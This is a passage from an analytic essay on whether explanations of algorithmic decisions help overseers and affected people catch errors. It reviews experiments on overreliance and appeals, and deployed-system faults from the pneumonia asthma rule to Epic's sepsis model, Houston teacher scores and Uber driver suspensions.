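where $p$ is the probability, in that person's opinion, that the model is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is what catching it is worth to them, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

Suppose a loan officer thinks that one recommendation in five is wrong, considers catching an error worth 20 minutes of work, and would always find an error by checking. A check is worth four minutes (0.2 × 1 × 20). Reassessing the application takes ten minutes, so the officer accepts the recommendation without checking. If an explanation reduces the work to two minutes, the officer will check. But if the same explanation is so convincing that the officer now thinks only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, a check is worth one minute, and the officer will again accept the recommendation without checking.

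The same explanation can therefore reduce the effort of checking and also make checking seem unnecessary. A highlighted route through a maze greatly reduces that effort. A fluent paragraph about a mole makes the diagnosis sound more believable but does little to help members of the public check it, since they cannot judge the features the paragraph mentions. Physicians can compare the paragraph with what they know, so $q$ is higher for them.

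The maze studies support this account directly. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and offered some people more money for correct answers, and overreliance changed as predicted. The account also fits the finding that people spent less time on suggestions they already agreed with. For the other experiments, though, it is partly hindsight, because it is easy to say after an explanation has failed that checking it must have taken too much effort. A stronger test would be to measure the effort of checking first and then predict which explanations will work.

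A highlighted route, like a worked solution to a puzzle, is useful whether or not it shows how the AI found the answer. For a loan, an explanation might make checking easier by pointing to a fact that the officer can verify, such as Marek's income, but only if it accurately shows what the model used. If the file is correct, no explanation lets the officer check in two minutes whether Marek would have repaid.

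### Whether better explanations would do better

Buijsman responds to the disappointing experiments by arguing that the explanations had not made people better at predicting the model, and so had not given them an understanding of it.

The apartment experiment is a problem for this argument. People who saw the short formula got better at predicting the model, but seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model's large errors. Marusich and colleagues describe another such case, in which Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP results into short stories. The stories greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not change whether they agreed with its decisions. Agreement is a poor measure of whether people caught errors, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with apartments.

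How well people predict a model's output may also be a poor measure of the understanding overseers need. Spillner and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Buçinca's group, people's results on such substitute tasks did not predict how well they made real decisions with an AI's help. Someone who knows exactly how a formula weighs bathrooms can still fail to notice that an apartment has too many of them, because spotting that error also requires knowing about apartments.

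Buijsman is right that many failures involved explanations that people did not understand, and that these failures are weak evidence about better explanations. But understanding a model is not enough by itself to catch its errors. The explanations that succeeded mostly helped people check the *answer*. It is still unknown whether a deeper understanding of the model's reasoning would help when people can't check the answer.

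### Members of the public, short tasks and frequent errors

Many of these experiments used members of the public, who may behave differently from trained overseers. The physicians in the skin experiment resisted wrong advice, and experience with AI made people more sceptical in the dropout experiment. But expertise does not reliably protect people against wrong advice. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment followed biased models, the radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from a ranked list, and the evaluators in the innovation competition were also experienced.

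The tasks were also short, with participants seeing 12 photographs, 15 students or 20 patients, usually in one session. A loan officer who works with a model for a year could learn from its explanations where it tends to fail, such as with seasonal workers, or could get bored and stop reading them. Neither effect would show up in 20 minutes. The photographs and summaries also left out much of what professionals normally use, including physical examinations and full medical histories.

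The recent experiments used explanations from versions of GPT-4, which are now old. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and, after comparing the texts, did not expect the results to change much, but they did not repeat the experiment with people. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes for overseers to catch, and this may matter more than how well the models write.

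The models in most of these experiments were wrong about 15% to 35% of the time, because researchers need enough errors to study. Many real overseers see far fewer errors. Suppose the loan officer from the earlier example reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and still overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The officer catches 6 errors but also overrides 198 correct recommendations. To catch the same 6 errors with no more than 6 needless overrides, the officer would need a sensitivity of about 2.8 instead of 1.1.

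People are unlikely to catch a model's errors just by adjusting how much they trust it. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. When errors are rare, an overseer needs a way to find the few recommendations worth checking. If every recommendation comes with an explanation, an officer reviewing 1,000 recommendations has 1,000 explanations to read.

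## Studies of people who receive an explanation of a decision against them

A person affected by a decision usually gets only one explanation and has good reason to read it closely, whereas an overseer may have a thousand to read. The CJEU and philosophers such as Buijsman expect the explanation to help this person contest a mistake, but it might instead persuade them to accept the decision, even if the decision is wrong.

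### An experiment on court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read a process explanation of how the AI worked, some read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. A November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

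| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. Whether it is good depends on whether the rulings are correct. Not appealing a correct ruling saves everyone involved time and money, but someone who doesn't appeal a wrong one loses a case they should have won, and the court never finds out about its mistake.

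Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 200 of them wrongly, and that without an explanation 60% of those 200 and 60% of the other 800 would appeal. Suppose also that explanations reduce the total from 600 appeals to 450. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | No explanation | Explanation that informs | Explanation that only reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 200 wrong rulings | 120 | 160 | 90 |
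| Appeals against the 800 right rulings | 480 | 290 | 360 |
| All appeals | 600 | 450 | 450 |

The informative explanation makes people better at telling wrong rulings from right ones (their sensitivity rises from 0 to about 1.2). The reassuring one only makes them less willing to appeal, and 30 more wrong rulings stand. According to the press release, the Dublin researchers varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was correct. Their averages correspond to the bottom row of the table, which is the same for both explanations.

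Some of the results do suggest that the explanations reassured people. A general explanation of how an AI works tells people little about whether it was wrong in their own case, yet it reduced their intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Feeling respected also accounted for an estimated 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, and a court can make people feel respected with a false explanation. But this estimate is less certain than the main result, because people who felt respected may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their trust.

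### Explanations, human review and the chance to appeal

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of perceived fairness, including informational fairness (whether people got a thorough and understandable account of a decision) and procedural fairness (whether the process was consistent, was open to correction and let them give their views). *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested what affects each. Its 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan. The study used a fictional applicant because people tend to judge a process by whether it favoured them.

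They varied three features of the story independently:

- Participants saw either just the list of information the bank had requested, or also the weight of each item and the changes that would have got Kim the loan.
- The system was either fully automatic or passed cases to a bank employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and submit new information to the same system, or could ask a new person to decide again.

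Explanations raised informational fairness, and the chance to appeal raised procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Procedural fairness predicted how fair people thought the decision was overall more strongly than informational fairness did. A bank that wants people to see its decisions as fair might therefore gain more from offering appeals than from explaining its model.

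The chance to appeal made the process seem fairer by about the same amount whether or not Kim also had an explanation. This result is compatible with people needing reasons to contest a decision, because nobody in the experiment had to write Kim's appeal, which is when the lack of reasons would have become a problem.

Participants doubted that Kim had much say in the process, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human decision-maker. In an exploratory analysis, explanations seemed to raise informational fairness ratings most among people who knew little about AI, who are probably least able to notice a bad explanation.

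In a newer experiment with loan applicants, Chuan, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, found that explaining a loan system with a decision tree raised both perceived informational fairness and perceived procedural fairness, even among people it had refused. The chance to appeal also raised both. A decision tree sets out the steps of a procedure, which may be why it affected people's view of the process more than Kim's list of weights did.

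In all these experiments, people judged decisions in scenarios. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people in 23 groups divide goods among themselves with Spliddit, a website that runs fair-division algorithms. Participants assigned points to the items they wanted and received a division. They then saw how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for and received. Finally, each group could discuss the result and change it.

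The explanation made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others, often with good reason. Some who had missed their first choice felt better when they saw that everyone's share was worth about the same. Others had been content until they saw that the shares were very uneven. An informative explanation should change people's views in this way, but this one did so by showing people one another's results, and a bank cannot show Dana the files of the applicants it approved.

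The explanation also led twelve participants to blame an unsatisfactory result on whoever had entered the points. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." This was reasonable, because the algorithm followed a known formula. But a borrower who reads that her debts were too high might blame herself in the same way, even if the model had given debt far too much weight.

All the groups considered their division fair once they had the chance to change it, though only 22% did so. Seventeen participants said that trying alternatives had made them realise the algorithm's result might be the best available. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the discussion may explain part of the change in opinion. The result still suggests that people can think better of a decision because they could have changed it, even if they never do. An appeals process that hardly anyone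 uses could therefore make a lender look fair without correcting any mistakes.

### What people want to know

Before the experiment about Kim, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people what they would contest in a loan refusal. Twenty-eight said the factors behind the decision and their weights, which was the most common answer. Ten objected to any use of AI. A counterfactual does not give the weights, and a description of the model's reasoning does not address the objection that the bank should not be using a model.

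In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people ask their own questions. They recruited 24 people from a job agency and a housing complex whose residents were mostly retired, and asked them whether an institution should adopt one of two systems. One predicted people's chances of finding work, and the other was a wristband that monitored older people's health. Participants who thought a system was risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

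Participants became more confident after hearing the answers, but they still had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it. Some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. People who become more confident despite gaps in their understanding could accept a wrong decision, although these participants were judging whole systems and had no decision against them to contest.

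Kolarova and Schmude (2025) conclude in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need to know a system's purpose and how an institution uses it, as well as how it processes their data. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues report interviews with 21 people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees, who had rented out their homes, wanted to work through a decision together with someone, get support in contesting it, and know who was responsible for it.

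Court judgments are a useful comparison because judges already give written reasons. *JudgmentLens* (2026) presents an AI tool for reading judgments and reports a survey of 34 people, who had most difficulty with the judge's reasoning, the references to statutes and the rules on which evidence counts. They often had the relevant information but could not see how the evidence, the claims and the reasoning were connected. In interviews, people also wanted help preparing their next steps. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions as judges do, but these results suggest that many borrowers would need help using such a justification.

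### What stops people from objecting

People who understand a decision may still not challenge it. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India, and six people who had applied for or were using housing assistance near Boston, as well as case managers, lawyers, charity workers and officials. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, so the obstacles the study found do not come from opaque models, and a better explanation of a model would not remove them.

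Near Chennai, applicants lost pay when they travelled to government offices, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received an application. Residents of one village said that a local leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. People who feared officials still contested decisions, often by writing letters as a group. Near Boston, applicants generally had 10 days to answer the housing authority's letters. Some people there were unwilling to appeal at all, and immigrants and people who spoke little English could see an appeal as risky.

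One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, did not want to "stir up trouble" when the housing authority denied her priority status. She appealed with a case manager's help and won. When the researchers asked whether she knew why the authority had turned her down, she said she still did not understand.

Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, told Harvard's engineering school that the study challenges the assumption that explanations are the most effective route to redress. Her case shows that a decision subject can win an appeal without understanding the decision. But the explanation was still useful, because her case manager understood the denial and knew how to use that understanding to guide her through the appeal.

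A housing official also described appeals held only so that staff could sit down with people and explain what an application needed. An earlier explanation would have prevented these appeals without leaving any mistake uncorrected. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), many policy texts call for explainability without specifying whether explanations should come before or after a decision, or cover the whole system or a single case. The housing applicants would probably have found a clear account of the requirements before they applied more useful than any explanation of the refusal.

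### From intentions to appeals

The participants in Dublin could state an intention to appeal at no cost. Someone who weighs up a real appeal will go ahead if

$$p \times V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as the person sees it, $V$ is what winning is worth to them, and $c$ is the cost of appealing, including lost pay and worry.

Suppose a loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant who was refused it. An appeal costs $400, and the applicant thinks it has a 30% chance of succeeding. That makes the appeal seem worth $600, so the applicant appeals. An explanation that makes the refusal sound reasonable might lower the estimate to 10%, which makes the appeal seem worth only $200, and the applicant gives up. An explanation that reveals a false entry in the file might raise the estimate to 80%, which makes the appeal seem worth $1,600. But if an appeal costs $1,800, the applicant gives up in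 all three cases, and only cheaper appeals or free help would change that.

The drop in the Dublin ratings is therefore weak evidence of how many real appeals explanations would prevent. The effect could be small if costs already deter most people, or large if many are close to undecided about appealing.

Researchers have rarely measured what happens to the people affected by a decision. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected an individual whose case had gone through it. Evaluations instead reported how satisfied the systems' operators were and how much time they thought they had saved. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) criticizes most studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves and ignoring people's right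 to contest decisions.

A decisive study would record what people do after receiving decisions that independent reviewers have checked. It would assign people at random to one of four letters:

- a refusal with no explanation
- a refusal with a courteous message that says nothing about the reasons
- a refusal with a faithful explanation
- a refusal with a plausible but false explanation.

The courteous message would show how much of the effect comes from feeling respected, and the false explanation would show whether people can tell when an explanation misleads them. Half of each group would also get free help from a case worker. The researchers would count appeals separately for right and wrong decisions. They would also have to count reversals, because an appeal can fail if it lacks the kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

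A lender could run part of this study on real applicants by varying its letters. Records of appeals and lawsuits cover only the people who objected, so reviewers would have to recheck the refusals that nobody appealed, which would be expensive. If 5% of refusals are wrong and a different letter raises the share of those that people appeal from 20% to 30%, comparing just two letters would take about 12,000 refusals to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

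Lenders could not lawfully send false explanations, so that part would have to be done in a laboratory. Researchers could pay people for a task, have a program mark some correct answers as wrong, charge a small fee for appeals, and pay everyone in full at the end. They could make half the decisions wrong, so a few hundred participants might be enough. But participants would be arguing over only a few dollars, and they wouldn't lose a day's pay or have to fear the official who hears the appeal.

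## How faults in deployed systems were found and decisions overturned

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors. Nobody has a list of the errors in a system in everyday use, so a fault can go unnoticed for years. Several cases are documented well enough to show who noticed the fault, what information they had and what happened next.

Some of these systems were too complex for anyone to follow, while others were merely secret. Critics of opaque AI cite both kinds, but only the complex ones test the argument that overseeing opaque models requires explanations.

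### Faults found by reading a model

The pneumonia model that Selbst and Barocas discuss came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Researchers often score such a model by the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86, well above the 0.77 of logistic regression, a standard simple model.

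Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team found the fault through a less accurate model it was also training, which produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. At the next project meeting, doctors traced the pattern to the better care these patients received.

The researchers were sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), they knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma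 pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one number.

Two decades later, a new kind of readable model showed that they were right to worry about other patterns. Caruana and colleagues trained it on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and doctors can look at a graph of each one. It had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. Neither pattern had shown up in the 1990s rules. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy, which was 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression.

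This fault is a strong argument for models that people can read, because the usual accuracy tests could not have exposed it. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, so a test on those records would have given the network a better score for learning the dangerous pattern. A trial might have revealed the problem, but only after hospitals had sent some of these patients home based on the network's predictions.

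The asthma case is much weaker evidence for post-hoc explanations, because the researchers inferred what the neural network had learned by reading a different model trained on the same data, not by explaining the network itself. They also had to know what the predictions were for to judge that the asthma pattern was a fault. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want a model that includes the pattern.

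Post-hoc explanations did play a part for chest X-rays. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease from an X-ray. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks rely on. The 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images of other patients came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to predict which patients were infected.

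The networks did well on new images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find out why. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. Maps can highlight such things even when a network ignores them, as Adebayo and colleagues found with hospital tags. DeGrave's team therefore swapped the letters between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the networks' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

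A test on outside data revealed that something was wrong, and the maps helped identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues argue that such tests are not enough, because some misleading cues are the same everywhere. The position of the patient's body, for example, differed between infected and uninfected patients in a similar way in both collections, so a network that relied on it could pass the outside test. They conclude that hospitals should not use such models until someone has examined them with explanation methods. Their results support this if people also check the explanations by experiment, as the team did.

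Researchers can also find misleading cues without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each try to tell infected from uninfected patients using one irrelevant property of an X-ray. On COVIDx, a public dataset, the programs that used image sharpness and contrast succeeded, so a diagnostic model trained on that dataset could rely on the same properties. The programs failed on three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, each program tests for only one cue, so someone has to suspect that cue first.

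Neither fault reached patients through these models, because the pneumonia team never used its neural network in a hospital and DeGrave and colleagues built theirs for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models for COVID-19 imaging, and gives misleading cues as a major reason.

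### Faults found from outcomes

American hospitals used a system that gave patients a score meant to reflect how much extra care they needed. Patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that included dedicated nurses. For other patients above the 55th percentile, doctors received background information and decided whether to enrol them.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who automatically qualified, instead of 17.7%.

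The model had learned to predict medical costs without using race as an input, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions underestimated how sick Black patients were.

Explanations of individual scores probably would not have exposed this. From a faithful explanation, a doctor might have learned that a patient's score was low because of low medical bills the year before. That sounds reasonable, and the doctor could not have told from it that equally sick patients of another race had higher bills. The fault was in what the developers had chosen to predict. A one-line description of that choice would have been more useful than an account of how the model weighed its inputs.

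Obermeyer and colleagues needed more than outcomes to find the cause. They knew the system's inputs and what it had learned to predict, which outside researchers usually do not, but they did not need to follow its calculations. They tested their diagnosis by training new models with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from predicting costs alone reduced the bias by 84%.

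The doctors had a chance to correct the scores, but their decisions made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same score, and 26.9% if it had chosen the sickest. The doctors thus achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, and even that could be due to chance.

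Hospitals also discovered from patient outcomes that a widely used sepsis warning system was unreliable. The software company Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known test in 2021. At their hospital, the system missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

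The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, so an expert could have read it if Epic had published it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may have performed badly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have given them no new information. Hospitals could have spotted this problem from a list of inputs before they installed the system, but they would have needed patient records to find out how many cases it missed.

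Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is complex as well as secret. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new one scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same scale as the pneumonia models, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, still only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, so publishing a fault does not by itself get a system replaced.

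The result of an outcome check also depends on which predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. It scored 0.86 when they counted only each patient's highest prediction before developing sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The lower figure is closer to the performance a nurse experiences when responding to each alert as it comes.

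### Decisions that people could not check

People who lost work or care because of a score usually had no statistics about other people. They had to find out how the system had scored them, and the organisation using it often could not or would not tell them.

Houston's school district rated its teachers between 2011 and 2015 with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it sent some teachers letters proposing to dismiss them because of low scores. Their union sued.

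The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described a system for scoring teachers that nobody outside SAS could check. SAS kept its method secret even from the school district, which never audited the scores. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. The district acknowledged mistakes could happen, but would not promptly correct one, because recalculating one teacher's score might change everyone else's.

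The court's precedents entitle a teacher facing dismissal to learn the reason in enough detail to show any error. Courthouse News reported that the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had violated this right. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

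The teachers won without showing that any score was wrong. Their case supports the view that missing information can block a challenge, but it doesn't show how many challenges would have succeeded with better information. To find a data-entry mistake, a teacher needed the data and a way to repeat the calculation, not just an explanation. A sentence saying that the teacher's students had made little progress in mathematics would not have revealed the mistake.

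Lawyers who got access to a system found specific faults. In Idaho, a formula set the care budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained the formula and the data behind it. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and gaps, then derived the formula from the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held the state's use of the formula unconstitutional.

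In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Many people lost hours, and the nurses who assessed them could not say why. The resulting lawsuits revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and cerebral palsy. These faults made the case more persuasive, but a state court stopped the use of the algorithm in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

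In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, neither parents nor officials could see why the tax authority's model had singled out a claim. From 2013, the authority used the model, which was trained on past claims, to select applications for manual checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told what had raised the scores. Parents who asked for their files got pages that the authority had largely blacked out.

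The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, often demanding that they repay their entire childcare allowance. The problem became public because a lawyer noticed that many of her clients had received the same treatment, and the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament then investigated. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A faithful explanation that mentioned citizenship might have led an official to object. But many accusations came from investigations of childcare agencies and did not involve the model. Explaining the model also would not have changed the demands for full repayment, which came from a harsh interpretation of the law that officials and courts had accepted for years.

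### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to find out how automated systems had treated them. Uber had dismissed some of them for alleged fraud. It argued that its staff had reviewed these cases, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and Ola to disclose information about how it used fraud scores. This gave the drivers a way to find out what they had to answer, but did not clear them of fraud.

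A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020, a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company about €825 million. The exact amount was €824,990,000, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) and the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026).

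Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that no person had been involved in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

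Uber has appealed. The company says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has stopped the violations, so the two statements may partly describe different periods.

To reach its decision, the authority had to establish that Uber's software acted alone and that drivers lost income as a result. It did not have to explain the software. A rule that suspends people below a certain rating is not complex, but six years passed between the complaint and the fine, and the authority's published findings do not identify which drivers Uber suspended by mistake.

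Other recent European cases mostly concern credit checks. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. Like the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, these cases settle what companies may do or must disclose. They provide little evidence of whether people who receive an explanation then find a mistake.

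### What exposed each fault

The table groups the cases by the information that first exposed the fault. Several involved more than one kind.

| Exposed by | System | Why people could not follow it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An explanation** | Pneumonia neural network | Complexity | The team never used it on patients |
| **An explanation**, after outside tests had raised the alarm | COVID-19 X-ray networks | Complexity | Researchers warned against using such models without further checks |
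| **Outcome data** | Health-cost model | Secrecy; the researchers did not need to follow its calculations | Predicting illness as well as cost reduced the bias |
| **Outcome data** | Epic's first sepsis model | Secrecy | Epic released a new version, but many hospitals kept the old one |
| **Access to data or code** | Houston teacher scores | Secrecy, and a calculation that an expert with partial access could not repeat | The district settled |
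| **Access to data or code** | Idaho care budgets | Secrecy | A court ruled against the formula |
| **Access to data or code** | Arkansas care hours | Fixed rules that staff could not explain | A court stopped its use |
| **Complaints** | Dutch childcare benefits model | Secrecy towards parents; officials saw scores without reasons | The government resigned |
| **Complaints** | Uber and Ola, Amsterdam cases | Secrecy | The court ordered the companies to disclose more |
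| **Complaints** | Uber's automatic suspensions | Secrecy; at least the ratings rule was simple | A fine, now under appeal |

Post-hoc explanations did not expose a fault in a system already in use in any of these cases. The two faults that people found by inspecting models' reasoning were in models that never reached patients. Hardly anyone in the other cases had an explanation, so these cases don't show that explanations are useless in practice. But the best-known failures of deployed systems provide little direct support for the claim that explanations catch errors.

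Secrecy was a more common obstacle than the opacity of the models themselves. In Idaho, a spreadsheet and its data were enough for the lawyers to make their case. Houston's teachers asked for code and data, and a heat map or a list of the most important inputs would not have met their request. These disputes are good evidence that disclosure helps, but weaker evidence about models that remain opaque after it.

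Complexity is still a significant problem. Secrecy can hide it, because people can't tell whether a system is too complex to follow until they have access to it. Many of these systems were also old and fairly simple. If a state replaced Idaho's formula with a large neural network and published every parameter, lawyers would still not know why a client's budget had fallen.

### Faults that left no record

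Published cases include only faults that somebody noticed, and some faults are much easier to notice than others. A suspended driver knows at once that something has happened. The Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study may never have known the care programme existed, so they had no reason to complain about being left out. People who benefit from an error rarely report it. Even those who know about a decision may not know their rights. PPC Land cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision.

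Faults that developers fix before release seldom become public. If explanations help engineers most at that stage, a list of failures in deployed systems will understate the value of explanations. The pneumonia case is known because the researchers wrote about it, and other teams may have dropped models for similar reasons without reporting it.

The number of published cases in which a method found a fault is weak evidence of how well that method works. Suppose that hospitals check the outcomes of 50 faulty models and find the fault in 10, while researchers inspect the reasoning of 10 other faulty models and find the fault in 5. The published record would contain twice as many faults found from outcomes, although inspection worked half the time and outcome checks only a fifth of the time. To compare the methods, we would also need to know how often people tried each one and failed.

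There is a way to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, which ecologists use to count animals. Two teams examine the same systems independently. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, and $m$ of these are the same, then the total number is roughly

$$\frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 18 different faults, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are obvious to both teams and others are hard for either to find. Comparing the lists would be more informative if one team had explanations and the other had only outcome data, because the faults only one team found would show what each kind of information adds.

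## Ways to oversee a model without explaining it

People found most known faults in deployed systems through outcomes, complaints or access to data. An organisation can collect such information deliberately, give an opaque model a smaller role, or use a model simple enough to read. If one of these approaches works well enough, oversight can be effective without explanations, even where explanations would help.

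### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Dana's bank can oversee its model without understanding how it works. It can test the model on old applications left out of its training, and then keep checking the model's estimates against actual repayments. If 1,000 borrowers each have an estimated 0.90 probability of repaying and only 820 repay, something is wrong.

But the comparison leaves out everyone the bank refused, including Dana. To learn whether they would have repaid, the bank would have to lend to some of them. Suppose it lends to 200 randomly chosen applicants who scored about 0.30. If the model is right, about 60 will repay. If 110 repay, the bank has been turning away good borrowers. The test is expensive, because about 140 borrowers will default if the model is right, and slow, because loans can take years to default.

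Tests in medicine can have a similar gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that rates mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave their highest score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, after a normal result. A hospital that tested the newer version only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, but would not have learned that the program was no better at detecting the cancers they miss.

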